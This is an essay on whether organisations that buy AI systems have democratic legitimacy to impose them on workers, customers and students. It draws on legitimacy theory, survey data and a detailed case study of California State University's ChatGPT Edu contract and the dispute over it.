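# Democratic legitimacy when enterprise buyers, not citizens, decide AI adoption

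## What it means to ask whether AI adoption is legitimate

Companies, public agencies, hospitals and universities buy AI systems and use them on people who had no part in the purchase. Asking whether this is democratically legitimate means asking what gives the buyer the right to decide, and whether the people affected should have had a say.

Suppose an insurance company buys software that monitors and scores every call at its call centre. The head of operations picks the product, the lawyers check the contract and the finance director signs it. A month later, the scores start to count towards the agents' bonuses. Callers hear a recorded message that the company may record calls for quality purposes. The insurer and the software vendor certainly agreed to this arrangement. The agents signed employment contracts with a clause about monitoring, some of them years ago. The callers did no more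 than stay on the line after hearing the message.

The insurer is an enterprise buyer, an organisation, private or public, that buys an AI system for its own operations. The agents and callers are affected non-buyers, meaning workers, customers, clients or residents whom the system affects but who took no part in buying it. Adoption is the decision to put the system into regular use. It does not include the vendor's development of the software or a few weeks' trial with one team. A council that buys a tool for sorting benefit claims is also an enterprise buyer, though voters have some control over a council that they do not have over an insurer.

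### Results, acceptance and entitlement

The question of legitimacy is whether the head of operations was entitled to make the decision. This is separate from whether the purchase has just results, which it doesn't if the software marks down agents with strong accents. It is also separate from public acceptance, which the purchase has if people tolerate or approve of it, for instance if hardly anyone complains.

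*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that writers on automated decisions often confuse these matters. It treats legitimacy as a relation between decision-makers, who hold power through a system, and decision subjects, who are subject to that power. Power here means the ability to make decisions alone when they affect other people's interests. The relation is legitimate when the power is morally permissible even though the people under it are free and equal to those who hold it. One system can involve several such relations. In the call centre, the vendor's engineers chose what counts as a polite call, the insurer chose to link pay to the result, and a team leader chooses what to do about a low score. Each has some power over the agent, and we can ask why each has it.

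On their view, good results do not settle that question. You may be a far better investor than your friend, and devoted to her interests, and still have no right to run her bank account. Joseph Raz and some other philosophers disagree, tying legitimacy to whether power achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative. If they are right, scoring software that treated agents more fairly than moody supervisors would have legitimate authority for that reason. The bank account example is a good reason to doubt this view. But separating legitimacy from results also limits what a charge of illegitimacy can prove. The apartheid government of South Africa had no right to rule, and it was still right to enforce the law against murder. Likewise, a hospital might have good reason to keep using a diagnostic tool that it adopted without proper authority.

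Acceptance also fails as a test because the public can be wrong about whether an institution's power is rightful, as it was about Enron and Volkswagen before their misconduct came out. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call an institution legitimate to the extent that the public believes it is. Stone and Mittelstadt call this descriptive legitimacy and distinguish it from normative legitimacy, which depends on whether the conditions for rightful power actually hold. They think the public is especially likely to misjudge automated systems, because vendors keep the workings private and computed scores look objective. People also stop questioning an institution once it is part of their daily routine, an effect Stone and Mittelstadt call embeddedness. This matters a good deal for enterprise purchases because attitudes often form after adoption, partly in response to it. If the agents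 have stopped complaining about their scores after two years, that is weak evidence that anyone had the right to impose them.

Companies already hold powers that the law has given them, such as hiring and firing, and Stone and Mittelstadt assume that these need no fresh justification. An insurer that prices policies with a new model, or an employer that screens applicants with one, may be acting within powers it already had. A new relation of power does need justification, and one arises when either the parties or the kind of power changes. Their example is COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants for American judges deciding on detention before trial. Its maker, Northpointe, gained an influence over detention that had belonged to the state, and the judges came to rely on scores whose workings were opaque.

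The call centre is a harder case. Supervisors have long listened in on calls, and a defender of the purchase can say that the software does the same job more evenly. A critic can answer that supervisors heard only a sample while the software hears every call, and that a vendor the agents have never met now decides what counts as good service. The critic's case seems stronger if a score alone can cost someone a bonus. If a supervisor still listens to the call before acting, much less has changed. Stone and Mittelstadt's account clarifies this dispute but doesn't settle it, because they offer no measure of how large a change has to be before a new justification is due.

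### Consent and authorisation

The most direct way to make power over people rightful is to get their agreement. Express consent is agreement stated in speech or writing. Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from a person's conduct, such as staying on the line after a recorded notice. Hypothetical consent is the agreement that people would give if they were reasonable and well informed. Since nobody has actually agreed in the hypothetical case, an appeal to it is an argument that the system is good for people, and it has the same weakness as other arguments from results.

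Actual consent counts only if it is informed and voluntary, and bought AI systems do badly on both conditions. A caller cannot consent to scoring she does not know about, and a notice that her call is being recorded does not disclose the scoring. Explaining the model to her would help, but according to Stone and Mittelstadt, she would arguably also need to know what data it was trained on, how it fits into the organisation's other procedures, and what that is likely to mean for her.

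Consent is voluntary only if people have a reasonable alternative, and they may not have one. There may be only one provider, as with a criminal court, or every provider in a sector may use similar systems, or the one that does not may be too far away. People who are poor or marginalised have the fewest alternatives, so if consent were the standard, they would be the most likely to live under illegitimate systems. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimate systems with low stakes. On that view, consent cannot legitimate the scoring of a call-centre agent who can escape it only by giving up her wages, because her stakes are high.

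One of the two replacements they consider is public reason, John Rawls's idea that power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. They find it too general for most practical choices. For instance, reasonable people will disagree about how many harmless defendants a court should detain by mistake to catch one additional dangerous defendant, and no principle that everyone shares will settle the question.

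Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which power over others is acceptable because everyone had equal influence over the decision to grant it. This would not require a public vote on each system, because legislatures and regulators could set the rules for automated decisions and leave the technical choices to experts. Insurance already works this way. Parliaments pass laws on who may sell it and on what terms, and insurers set premiums within those limits. Real democracies fall well short of equal influence, but Stone and Mittelstadt hold that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect process still confers some.

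A decision has democratic legitimacy in this sense if those subject to it had a fair share in making or authorising it. The agents can authorise a purchase without sitting in the purchasing meeting if they had a share in making a law that permits and limits such purchases. It is less clear whether employment law from before such software existed amounts to authorisation. It is also open to dispute how far a private purchase falls under the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some say in it.

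### What people say about control

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% of US adults think they have little or no control over the use of AI in their lives. In the underlying Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, conducted in June 2025, 61% wanted more control, up from 55% the year before, and 17% were comfortable with the control they had. Still, 73% would let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks.

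In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Two-thirds (67%) had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that a similar share, 64%, thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reports that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of that rise happened between 2022 and 2023, and the figure has barely changed since.

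Healthcare is closer to the call-centre case, since a hospital or practice chooses the system and the patient encounters it later. In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) report a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults in which 53% thought they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care. Most (63%) wanted more say, while 21% were comfortable with what they had. Nearly half (46%) did not know whether a provider had ever used AI in their care. Another 16% said that one had, but only 22% of this group felt they understood very or extremely well how it was used.

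Acceptance also depends heavily on the task. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that 78% were open to AI translating for a patient, most of them only if a human did a final review. For decisions on insurance claims, 46% wanted no AI involvement, and 5% would let AI decide alone. People on low incomes were less open than people on high incomes to AI for each of the eight tasks in the survey, and they are also likely to have the fewest other providers to turn to.

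British survey results are similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents, conducted with the Alan Turing Institute in autumn 2024. Half did not feel that decisions about AI represented their views and values, while 27% did. Only 18% had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits, a public service for which people have almost no alternative. Asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulation and 65% chose procedures for appeal. Appeal is a form of contestability, which means that affected people can challenge a decision before someone who can change it.

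Later British polling shows similar views. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports 89% support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers, and Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, contrasts the public's wish for binding controls with the lighter approach that the UK government and the EU have since preferred. When Nesta, a British innovation charity, and the pollster Opinium asked 2,050 people to choose between two opposing statements, 41% leaned towards the one that AI is dangerous or unproven and should stay out of the public sector, and 29% towards the other.

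People also care who is acting. In a 2025/26 survey by DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, 75% of respondents were comfortable with the public sector using data to find patterns and trends, and 54% were comfortable with businesses doing so. The question was about data in general, not AI. The gap almost closed when the purpose was to make better decisions and deliver services.

All this is good evidence that people want more control than they have, but it does not show that the insurer had no right to buy its software. People can want a say in a decision without being owed one. Passengers might like more influence over which aircraft an airline buys, for example, but few would think the airline wrongs them by not asking. Pew's general questions also do not specify who makes the decision, so they cover both the assistant on a person's own phone and the system her employer bought.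 Legitimacy is a relation between particular parties and has to be argued case by case.

Public confidence is an even poorer guide to legitimacy. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in government regulation of AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. In between, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. It would be odd if a hospital's right to adopt a diagnostic tool had changed in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans over those two years.

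More favorable public opinion would not prove that adoption was legitimate either. People often use whatever is available to them, even when they have doubts about it. Chatbot use among US adults rose from about a third to about half over that period, while views of AI stayed negative. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports similar concern in Britain, where half the public uses AI every week.

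The surveys are more directly relevant to legitimacy where they provide facts about consent. A patient who does not know whether her doctor uses AI has not given informed consent to it, even if she signed a form, and going by the 46% figure, many patients seem to be in this position. Democratic authorisation also faces a practical difficulty, because it would come from legislatures and regulators, and most Americans do not expect their government to regulate AI well. A law would still have authority despite their distrust, but few of them may regard a regulator's approval as their own.

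People who are affected by an AI system but don't buy it might also gain a share in the decision at points closer to the purchase. During procurement, the process of specifying, choosing, contracting for and monitoring what it buys, an organisation can write public requirements into the contract. It can also disclose to workers, customers or residents that a system is in use and what it does, since they can hardly object to a system they don't know about. Finally, it can consult them or their representatives, ideally before adoption. The strongest forms of consultation give them the power to refuse.

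## Who buys AI, and how a purchase reaches people who did not make it

Organisations make some of the decisions to adopt AI, and individuals make the rest. Which group accounts for more adoption depends on whether one counts users, money, firms or jobs.

### How much of AI adoption organisations decide

OpenAI has more individual users than business customers, but businesses bring in more of its revenue. OpenAI (2026) reported in August 2026 that its products reached more than a billion people a week and more than two million businesses. That month its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that enterprise revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Consumers had brought in about 60% of revenue at the start of the year, and Friar had not expected the two shares to be equal until the end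 of it.

Both figures come from one company, and they overlap, since an employee with a work account is a weekly user whose employer pays. Neither includes people whose only contact with the product is phoning an insurer that uses it to score calls.

The US Census Bureau has better evidence on firms. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey sends a questionnaire to each of about 1.2 million businesses every twelve weeks. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Bureau added detailed questions on AI. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the answers to compare AI use by firms as a whole, by business functions such as marketing, and by workers in their own tasks.

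Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function. Weighted by employment, so that larger firms count for more, the figure was 32%. Workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, or 41% when weighted. They conclude that AI spreads both from the top down and from the bottom up. At some firms workers use AI though the firm has not formally adopted it, and at others the firm has adopted it but no worker uses it for tasks. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) found the same mixture in Germany in *Low Barriers, High Stakes*. Of the nearly 10,000 employees they surveyed, 64% used AI tools, some because their employer had introduced them and some on their own initiative, though only 20% used them often.

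The two channels seem to differ in their effect on jobs. Firms that used AI in more functions, and that invested more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report that AI had reduced their employment. Workers' own use of AI for tasks had no significant link to job cuts once Bonney and colleagues controlled for those two factors. This supports the idea that the organisation's decision is the one to worry about, because a manager has to decide to put AI into a function, while a worker can start drafting emails with it alone. But this is only a correlation, and a firm that already meant to shrink may buy AI for that reason. Job losses were also rare. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that, in the same Census questions, 2.0% of businesses said AI had reduced their employment over six months and 2.3% said it had increased it.

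Between 21 September and 4 October 2026, 24.6% of US businesses used AI, up from 17.3% in early November 2025, according to a chart of Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms are much more likely to use it. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six most recent surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% in each size group below 50. Firms that large make up only 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve. A fairly small number of purchasing decisions can therefore affect a large part of the workforce.

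Other surveys give much higher rates than the Census Bureau does. Allen compared three of them at the end of 2025:

| Survey | Who answers | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses of all sizes | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
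| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

Allen thinks most of the spread comes from what each survey counts and whom it samples. The Census figure gives every firm equal weight, and most American firms are tiny. The 78% figure counts workers, most of whom have large employers. But the Census Bureau's own employment-weighted figure is only 32%, so switching from firms to workers closes less than a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%. The rest must come from which firms answered, how they understood the question and who filled in the form. Allen notes that the Bureau originally worded its question to pick up only substantial use, that about a tenth of its respondents do not know whether their firm uses AI, and that executives may now feel some pressure to say that it does. So at the end of 2025, the share of American workers whose employer had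 adopted AI was somewhere between a third and three-quarters.

Enterprises make only some of the decisions about AI adoption. Many people choose a chatbot for themselves, and many workers start using AI before their employers adopt it. But no individual can decide that software will score a whole call centre or sort a council's benefit claims. Where AI acts on other people at scale, an organisation has usually had to buy it or at least switch it on.

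### A purchase from need to use

The California State University, or Cal State, is a public system of 22 campuses with about 470,000 students. In February 2025 it announced that it would give all its students and staff ChatGPT Edu, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for educational institutions. The case is useful because reporters and opponents obtained internal documents that a private company could have withheld.

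A purchase starts when somebody inside the organisation describes a need, and that description limits which purchases are considered. Cal State's advisory committee on generative AI first met in January 2024, according to California State University's *Reimagining AI in Higher Education*. That summer the committee recommended, among other things, that all students, faculty and staff should have access to generative AI, as reported by The Orion, the student newspaper at Cal State's Chico campus. With the need defined as access for everyone, the remaining question was whose product to buy. The committee included students and faculty, and Cal State Fullerton's *ChatGPT General FAQ* mentions representatives of the faculty senate. AAUP's *Cal State's War on Working-Class Education*, by two professors who oppose the deal, counts two professors and one student on the committee and says that nobody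 had publicised it.

Next, the buyer has to find the money. Cal State had no dedicated budget for AI, and over two years it had diverted less than $200,000 to faculty development, testing and licences. It then paid about $17 million for eighteen months of ChatGPT Edu, from what the chancellor described as one-time funds. Per year, that came to a little over a tenth of one per cent of the system's annual budget of about $8.5 billion. But the system also faced a large cut in state funding, so a sum that looked minor to a finance office looked outrageous to a lecturer expecting to be laid off. People outside the budget process have no say at this step, and vendors can make the money easier to find. *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI offered the state's agencies ChatGPT Enterprise with no fee per user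 and half-price usage. An agency on those terms can open accounts for all its staff before anyone has to defend a large bill.

Cal State also chose the vendor internally, awarding a no-bid contract without inviting competing offers through a formal tender. Its chief information officer, Ed Clark, has said that the university evaluated and negotiated with several companies and that OpenAI was the most cost-effective. NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) quotes a December 2024 planning document that called the partnership "a huge branding opp[ortunity]". A university can want both a good price and good publicity, but students and lecturers get little out of the publicity.

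Many buyers then run a pilot, a trial with a small group. This is often the first time anyone asks the workers who will use the system what they think of it, but the employer picks the testers, and customers seldom hear about the trial. Cal State tested some AI platforms and paid for the tests from the same $200,000, so the tests can hardly have involved many of the half a million people who later got accounts.

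The chief procurement officer signed the contract on 17 January 2025 on behalf of the university's trustees, according to DeHoyos in *A dirty secret in disguise*, an opinion piece in The Orion. Later that month the administration presented its AI strategy at a trustees' meeting, where one trustee, Lillian Kimbell, mentioned union resistance to AI and said she hoped the university would work with faculty and employees "as we go forward". The chancellor told everyone else on 4 February, in a message titled *California State University Announces Landmark AI Initiative* (García, 2025). Katie Karroum, a vice president of the Cal State Student Association, learned of the deal from the press release. "We were not consulted when the contract was signed," she says in Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026). The faculty union found out the same way and wrote the next day to ask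 the university to stop until the two sides had bargained. A week later management replied that it was unclear what change required bargaining.

A purchase also reaches people through default settings, which most people never change. At Cal State, OpenAI does not train its models on what users type into ChatGPT Edu unless they opt in. That default is sensible, but nobody outside the purchase helped choose it. The university set no default for what students could use the chatbot for. It left that decision to campuses, and most campuses left it to individual professors. One student described a professor who required an AI note-taking app and another who was sad that her students would write with AI.

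Everyone else first encounters the system at the last step, when they use it. Faculty and staff got accounts first, and students followed in July 2025. *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reports that about 47% of students and staff had activated their accounts by September 2026. Only 0.7% of students and 16% of faculty had completed the voluntary training by April 2026.

Cal State surveyed its community about AI in autumn 2025, at least eight months after it signed the contract. More than 94,000 people responded, but the questionnaire had no question about whether they agreed with the purchase.

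### The dispute over renewal

Opponents organised around the contract's end date. The petition *Cancel ChatGPT Edu. Invest in Humans* argues that ChatGPT Edu is a general-purpose chatbot not designed for education, and that it differs from the free version only in its privacy and security features. Other objections concern shortcuts on coursework, the environmental cost, the use of copyrighted work in training, and reports of psychological harm to users. By March 2026 over 3,000 people had signed, including more than 1,600 faculty, students and alumni, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026).

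The university mainly argues that graduates will need to know how to use AI at work. It also argues that a shared subscription is fairer, and some professors agree. Zach Justus of the Chico campus points out that without one, students with money would buy the better version and the others would use the free one. He and a colleague, Nik Janos, add that ChatGPT Edu protects personal and research data better than the accounts people would otherwise use. This is a strong point, because cancelling the contract would not have stopped students from using ChatGPT. In the autumn survey, about 84% of students said they used it, most of them through the free version.

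Both sides also claim that the community supports them. Clark says that the petition does not reflect overall sentiment and that the advisory committee, which includes students and faculty, unanimously recommended renewal. He is right that 3,000 signatures are few in a system of more than half a million people. But the committee's unanimity is also weak evidence if the administration chose its members, and the sources disagree on how much say the faculty senate had in choosing them. In the survey, about 64% of students said AI had affected their learning positively, while about 65% doubted that it was benefiting education overall. A student can hold both views, and neither shows whether she would have chosen to spend $17 million on it.

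In May 2026 Cal State renewed its contract for three years at $13 million a year, EdSource (2026) reports. The new contract covers more than 470,000 students and 63,000 faculty and staff, so the price is about $24 per person per year. The university has also extended access to new graduates for up to a year and says it wants to move towards using several vendors over time, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature (2026).

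The faculty union, the California Faculty Association, has meanwhile pressed its claim that the university had to bargain first. The state's Public Employment Relations Board issued a complaint against Cal State in January 2026, which sent the case to a hearing without deciding it. The hearing has since opened and was due to continue on 23 July, according to the California Faculty Association's *CFA’s PERB Hearing on Management’s AI Initiative Now Underway*. A judge will then propose a decision, which either side can appeal. HSJ Chronicle's *Cal State Faculty Seek Protections as Campuses Test AI Tools* reports that one campus, Sacramento State, agreed in March to meet with the union before introducing bots whose main purpose is to do faculty work or evaluate faculty.

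In proposals for a new employment contract, the California State University (2026) sought in March to keep its right to "introduce, pilot, modify, or discontinue" AI systems and to discuss only the foreseeable impacts of its decisions. This would let the faculty union negotiate the consequences of a purchase but not the purchase itself. In June the union, the California Faculty Association (2026), proposed banning the use of AI to evaluate or monitor faculty and protecting both those who use AI and those who refuse to.

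The contract was still in dispute in late 2026. Students at San Diego State protested on 20 October and called on the university to cancel it, according to Hyson (2026), in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*. Farzan (2026) reports in *Cal State faculty say strike begins February 1* that around 97% of the faculty union voted to authorise a strike, which will begin on 1 February 2027 if there is no new employment contract. AI is only one of the subjects in the employment talks, so the vote does not measure opposition to ChatGPT.

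### AI that arrives in existing software

Cal State's agreement with OpenAI had a date, a price and a press release, but AI can also arrive as a new feature when an organisation updates or renews software it already licenses. The organisation then skips most of the steps above, because it defined the need, chose the vendor and set up the budget years ago for a product that did something else. There may be no pilot. Often the only decision left is whether an administrator leaves the feature on, which she may reasonably regard as routine maintenance.

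Something similar happened at Cal State, which already gets various services from Adobe. A sales order from August 2025 adds an AI assistant for Acrobat, Adobe's document software, for 64,259 users at $24 each, or about $1.5 million. The assistant summarises and answers questions about whatever document a member of staff opens, which might be a student's file. Under the order, Adobe will not train generative models on the university's data, with some exceptions. The petition and the San Diego protest were about ChatGPT rather than the Acrobat assistant.

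This kind of adoption is probably common. Among US firms that use AI, 16% said that over six months they had replaced existing software or equipment with systems that include AI, according to TechInformed's report on the Census paper. That figure leaves out software that gained an AI feature without being replaced. Some of the businesses that cannot tell the Census Bureau whether they use AI may have software like this. Buyers who don't know they have adopted AI can't be expected to have consulted anyone about it.

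### What it costs to stay out of reach

When an employer buys an AI system, using it or working under it can become a condition of a worker's job. If she left, she would lose wages while she looked for another job, any seniority she had built up and, like many Americans, her health insurance. Leaving is easiest for people whose skills are in short supply, who are also the most likely to be heard if they complain.

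Workers who are free not to use a system may still be unable to avoid its effects. Cal State's professors can ignore their own ChatGPT accounts, but they still have to deal with their students' use of it. Ryan Jenkins, who teaches philosophy at San Luis Obispo and chairs an AI task force for the union there, says he is not sure the university realised how much new work its initiative would require. He now holds exams in class, on paper. Students were using chatbots before the purchase, so the university did not create this problem alone, but it did make the better version free for everyone at once.

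Workers and managers also expect different things from AI, which is a reason not to treat the employer's decision as a stand-in for the workers' own. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, the executives predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees predicted a 0.5% rise. If the executives are right, many employees are going along with purchases they would see differently if they knew what their managers expect.

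Customers, patients and students encounter purchased AI systems as part of a service, and how easily they can leave depends on what else is available. Changing online shops takes a few minutes. Changing doctors may mean a longer journey, a new waiting list and a check on whether the insurer will pay. The new practice may also use AI, as 27.6% of US health care and social assistance businesses did by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied. A student who leaves Cal State may lose course credits and a year. Someone who claims benefits cannot take her claim to another government, so leaving means going without the money.

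Students who refuse to use an AI tool can still be affected by its purchase. Anyone at Cal State can decline to use ChatGPT, but students who decline still compete with classmates who use it. Yagmur Wernimont, an agriculture student who avoids AI because she thinks it makes people "dumber", fell behind while a classmate used ChatGPT to get full marks on an assignment. Some professors also responded to ChatGPT by using detection software, which tries to identify machine-written text and is often wrong. A student who has never used a chatbot can therefore be accused of cheating because her university bought both ChatGPT and the software meant to detect its use.

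AI purchases also spread because competitors feel they must follow. If a rival uses AI to answer customers faster or more cheaply, a firm that holds back may lose business. If it buys AI to keep up, its workers and customers end up with a system that even its managers might not have chosen freely. Once every alternative has adopted something similar, they can't avoid such systems by going to another firm.

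It is unclear how strong this pressure is. Bonney and colleagues found that firms with broader AI use performed better commercially, which could worry rivals, although successful firms may just have more money to spend on AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said that AI had not yet affected employment or productivity at their firms, but they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Much of the pressure to follow therefore seems to come from managers' expectations. If so, a vendor or an industry body can increase it just by making confident forecasts.

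EdSource's *Cal State goes all in on AI* (2026) describes the university's initiative as a bet that AI will transform the workplace, so students need to learn it before they graduate. In a budget request, Cal State warned of "falling behind in expertise" if it did not get money for AI, and Clark told state legislators, "We can't just sit back and let it go by." Employers' actual and expected purchases thus give universities a reason to buy AI, and graduates then arrive at work already used to the product.

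In November 2026 the University of California (UC), the state's other public university system, signed an agreement with OpenAI for ChatGPT Edu. It wanted to widen access to AI tools and lower costs for its campuses, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that UC went ahead even though faculty members called the deal "unwise". Neither report shows that UC acted because Cal State had, and individual campuses may already have been paying for AI. But the price had become more attractive. UC's agreement costs $1.2 million a year, less than a tenth of what Cal State agreed to in May and must now pay for three years. Since both systems now supply students with ChatGPT, Californians who want a public university that does not must look out of state, and some universities elsewhere,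 including Syracuse, Dartmouth and the University of Minnesota, have signed similar deals with AI companies.

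## Whether a company's purchase needs public consent

California's two university systems are public bodies, and Californians can at least vote for the politicians who fund them. Most enterprise buyers are companies spending their own money, and they aren't expected to hold a public vote before buying software. It is more plausible that the people a system acts on should have some say in whether and how the company uses it. Stone and Mittelstadt think that private power, like state power, needs to be legitimated because it can also affect people's careers, finances and health care. But they hold that the right method depends on the kind of power and on how burdensome the process would be. Anyone arguing for a public say therefore has to show who is owed one, over which purchases and in what form.

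### A say for everyone affected

The simplest argument for requiring public consent rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some say in it. A company that uses AI to score calls or screen job applications affects the interests of its agents, callers and applicants. By this principle, they should all have some say in whether the company uses AI this way.

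In *The All-Affected Principle*, the introduction to a 2024 volume, Fung and Gray trace the principle to a maxim in Justinian's law code that all must approve what touches all. The political scientist Robert Dahl, whom many credit with the modern version, applied it only to governments. So does the philosopher Robert Goodin, although he would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Most of the volume's other contributors extend the principle to companies, charities or even individuals. If being affected by a decision gives people a claim to a say in it, it is hard to see why companies' decisions should be exempt. An insurer's scoring software, for example, can harm an agent more than most of her local council's decisions do.

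Nearly every decision affects a great many people, which makes it hard to give everyone affected a say. Dahl thought that including everyone affected was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also pointed out that it could have strange results. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should take part in US elections because the outcome affected them so much. The results are even stranger for companies. When a bakery buys a faster oven, it affects the bakery across the road, the flour mill and everyone who likes fresh bread, but none of them should get a vote on the purchase.

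Fung and Gray describe several ways to narrow the principle. Its defenders can count only important interests, or only the interests of people who deal with the decision-maker repeatedly. They can give more influence to those with more at stake, as a parent-teacher association does by admitting the parents at one school and not the whole neighbourhood. People can also have influence without a vote, through union bargaining or a law that requires a company to review how its decision will affect them before it goes ahead. These limits exclude the rival bakery but still include the call-centre agent.

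What the principle requires depends mostly on these limits, though. Someone still has to decide which interests are important and how much influence they justify, and people who disagree about the insurer's software will probably disagree about that too. The principle is easier to defend in the modest use that Fung and Gray compare to a tripwire. If a decision harms someone's important interests and she has no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate. The company may have violated a right, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, in which case a vote would be the wrong remedy.

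### The firm as a government

Employees can also argue by comparing the firm to a state. People with authority over others should answer to them, at least when that authority is lasting and affects important parts of their lives. Managers have this kind of authority over employees, as states do over citizens. So managers should answer to employees too, including for the systems they buy to direct and monitor them.

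Dahl defended this comparison in the 1980s, and the political theorists Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras responded to the main objections in 2016. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson popularized it in *Private Government* (2017). As Cetty explains in *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, Anderson calls a government private when it has arbitrary power over people and does not answer to them, so a state's government can be private too. One of her examples is Ford, whose supervisors in the early twentieth century visited workers' homes unannounced to check on things like cleanliness and drinking.

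Anderson (2015), in *Equality and Freedom in the Workplace*, also explains where the employer's power comes from. An employment contract has to be open-ended, because nobody can list what each worker should do whenever a machine breaks down or a colleague fails to turn up. The worker therefore agrees to follow orders in general, and the employer decides everything that the law and the contract do not leave to the worker. Under employment at will, the default rule in the United States, the employer can also dismiss her for any reason that the law does not forbid. The agreement to follow orders extends to new software introduced later, so the insurer did not need to ask its agents to accept scoring.

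Critics reply that a manager is not much like a government. González-Ricoy, in *Little Republics*, examines four differences they cite and concludes that the comparison holds despite all four. One is that states can use physical force and firms cannot. But we want democratic control over a state's decisions even when they involve no force, such as issuing a public apology or deciding how to use its own land. And a threat of dismissal can be as compelling as some threats of force. A second difference is that employees choose their employer and can leave, while most people never chose their country. González-Ricoy answers by comparing the firm to a town. Moving out of a town is far easier than emigrating, yet we still think mayors should face elections.

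The state's authority also reaches further into people's lives than an employer's. An employer cannot ban a religion, but it can forbid a crucifix at work, listen to phone calls and change the rota without notice, and work takes up about half of most people's waking day. The remaining difference is that firms operate under the state's authority, which citizens already control. This amounts to the argument that the legislature has authorised companies' choices, which is answered more fully below.

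Firms exist largely because giving orders is more efficient than renegotiating a contract whenever something changes, so another objection is that a duty to consult might destroy this advantage. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that putting employee representatives on company boards would drain firms of capital and raise unemployment. Recent studies that González-Ricoy cites found neither effect and, if anything, more investment and higher output per worker. This is reassuring about board seats, but it is little evidence of what would happen if employees could block particular software.

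The comparison between a company and a state supports elected representatives, fair rules on dismissal and a right of appeal, but not a vote on every purchase. Even in a democracy, voters don't approve each thing the government buys. A tax office can replace its computers without a referendum, provided that it answers to ministers and the ministers answer to voters. González-Ricoy himself thinks representatives would probably serve workers better than direct votes, because decisions would take less time and effort. The comparison also doesn't cover callers, patients and job applicants, who are not under a manager's orders, so any claim they have must rest on other grounds.

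### Power that people cannot avoid

Taylor (2021), in *Public Actors Without Public Values*, makes an argument that can apply to private companies. It rests on the idea of domination, which people suffer when they depend on a much stronger actor that can treat them as it likes. Some technology companies have this kind of power over people who cannot opt out, so those companies need a better justification than that their business is legal and profitable.

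Taylor's clearest example is Cash Paymaster Services, a company that distributed welfare payments for the South African government. It used the data it gathered to help its sister companies sell products and services to the recipients, with the cost deducted from their welfare accounts. Recipients had formally agreed to the use of their data, but they could hardly refuse and still get their money.

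Taylor argues that legal and consumer checks on companies weaken each other, in response to the objection that companies already answer to the law and to their customers. The government steps in only when a company does something illegal, and leaves the rest to the market. But people can punish a company in the market only if they are its customers, and many of the people it affects are not. A caller who dislikes the scoring of her calls can change insurers. If a landlord turns her down because of a tenant-screening report, she can't take her business away from the firm that wrote it, because she isn't its customer.

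Taylor writes about companies that supply technology, and most enterprise buyers have far less reach. An insurer with twenty competitors does not dominate its callers just by scoring them. Taylor's argument applies to a buyer that people cannot avoid, such as the only hospital in the area or an employer with most of the local jobs. It may also apply when every insurer uses the same vendor, although the vendor then has more power than any one insurer.

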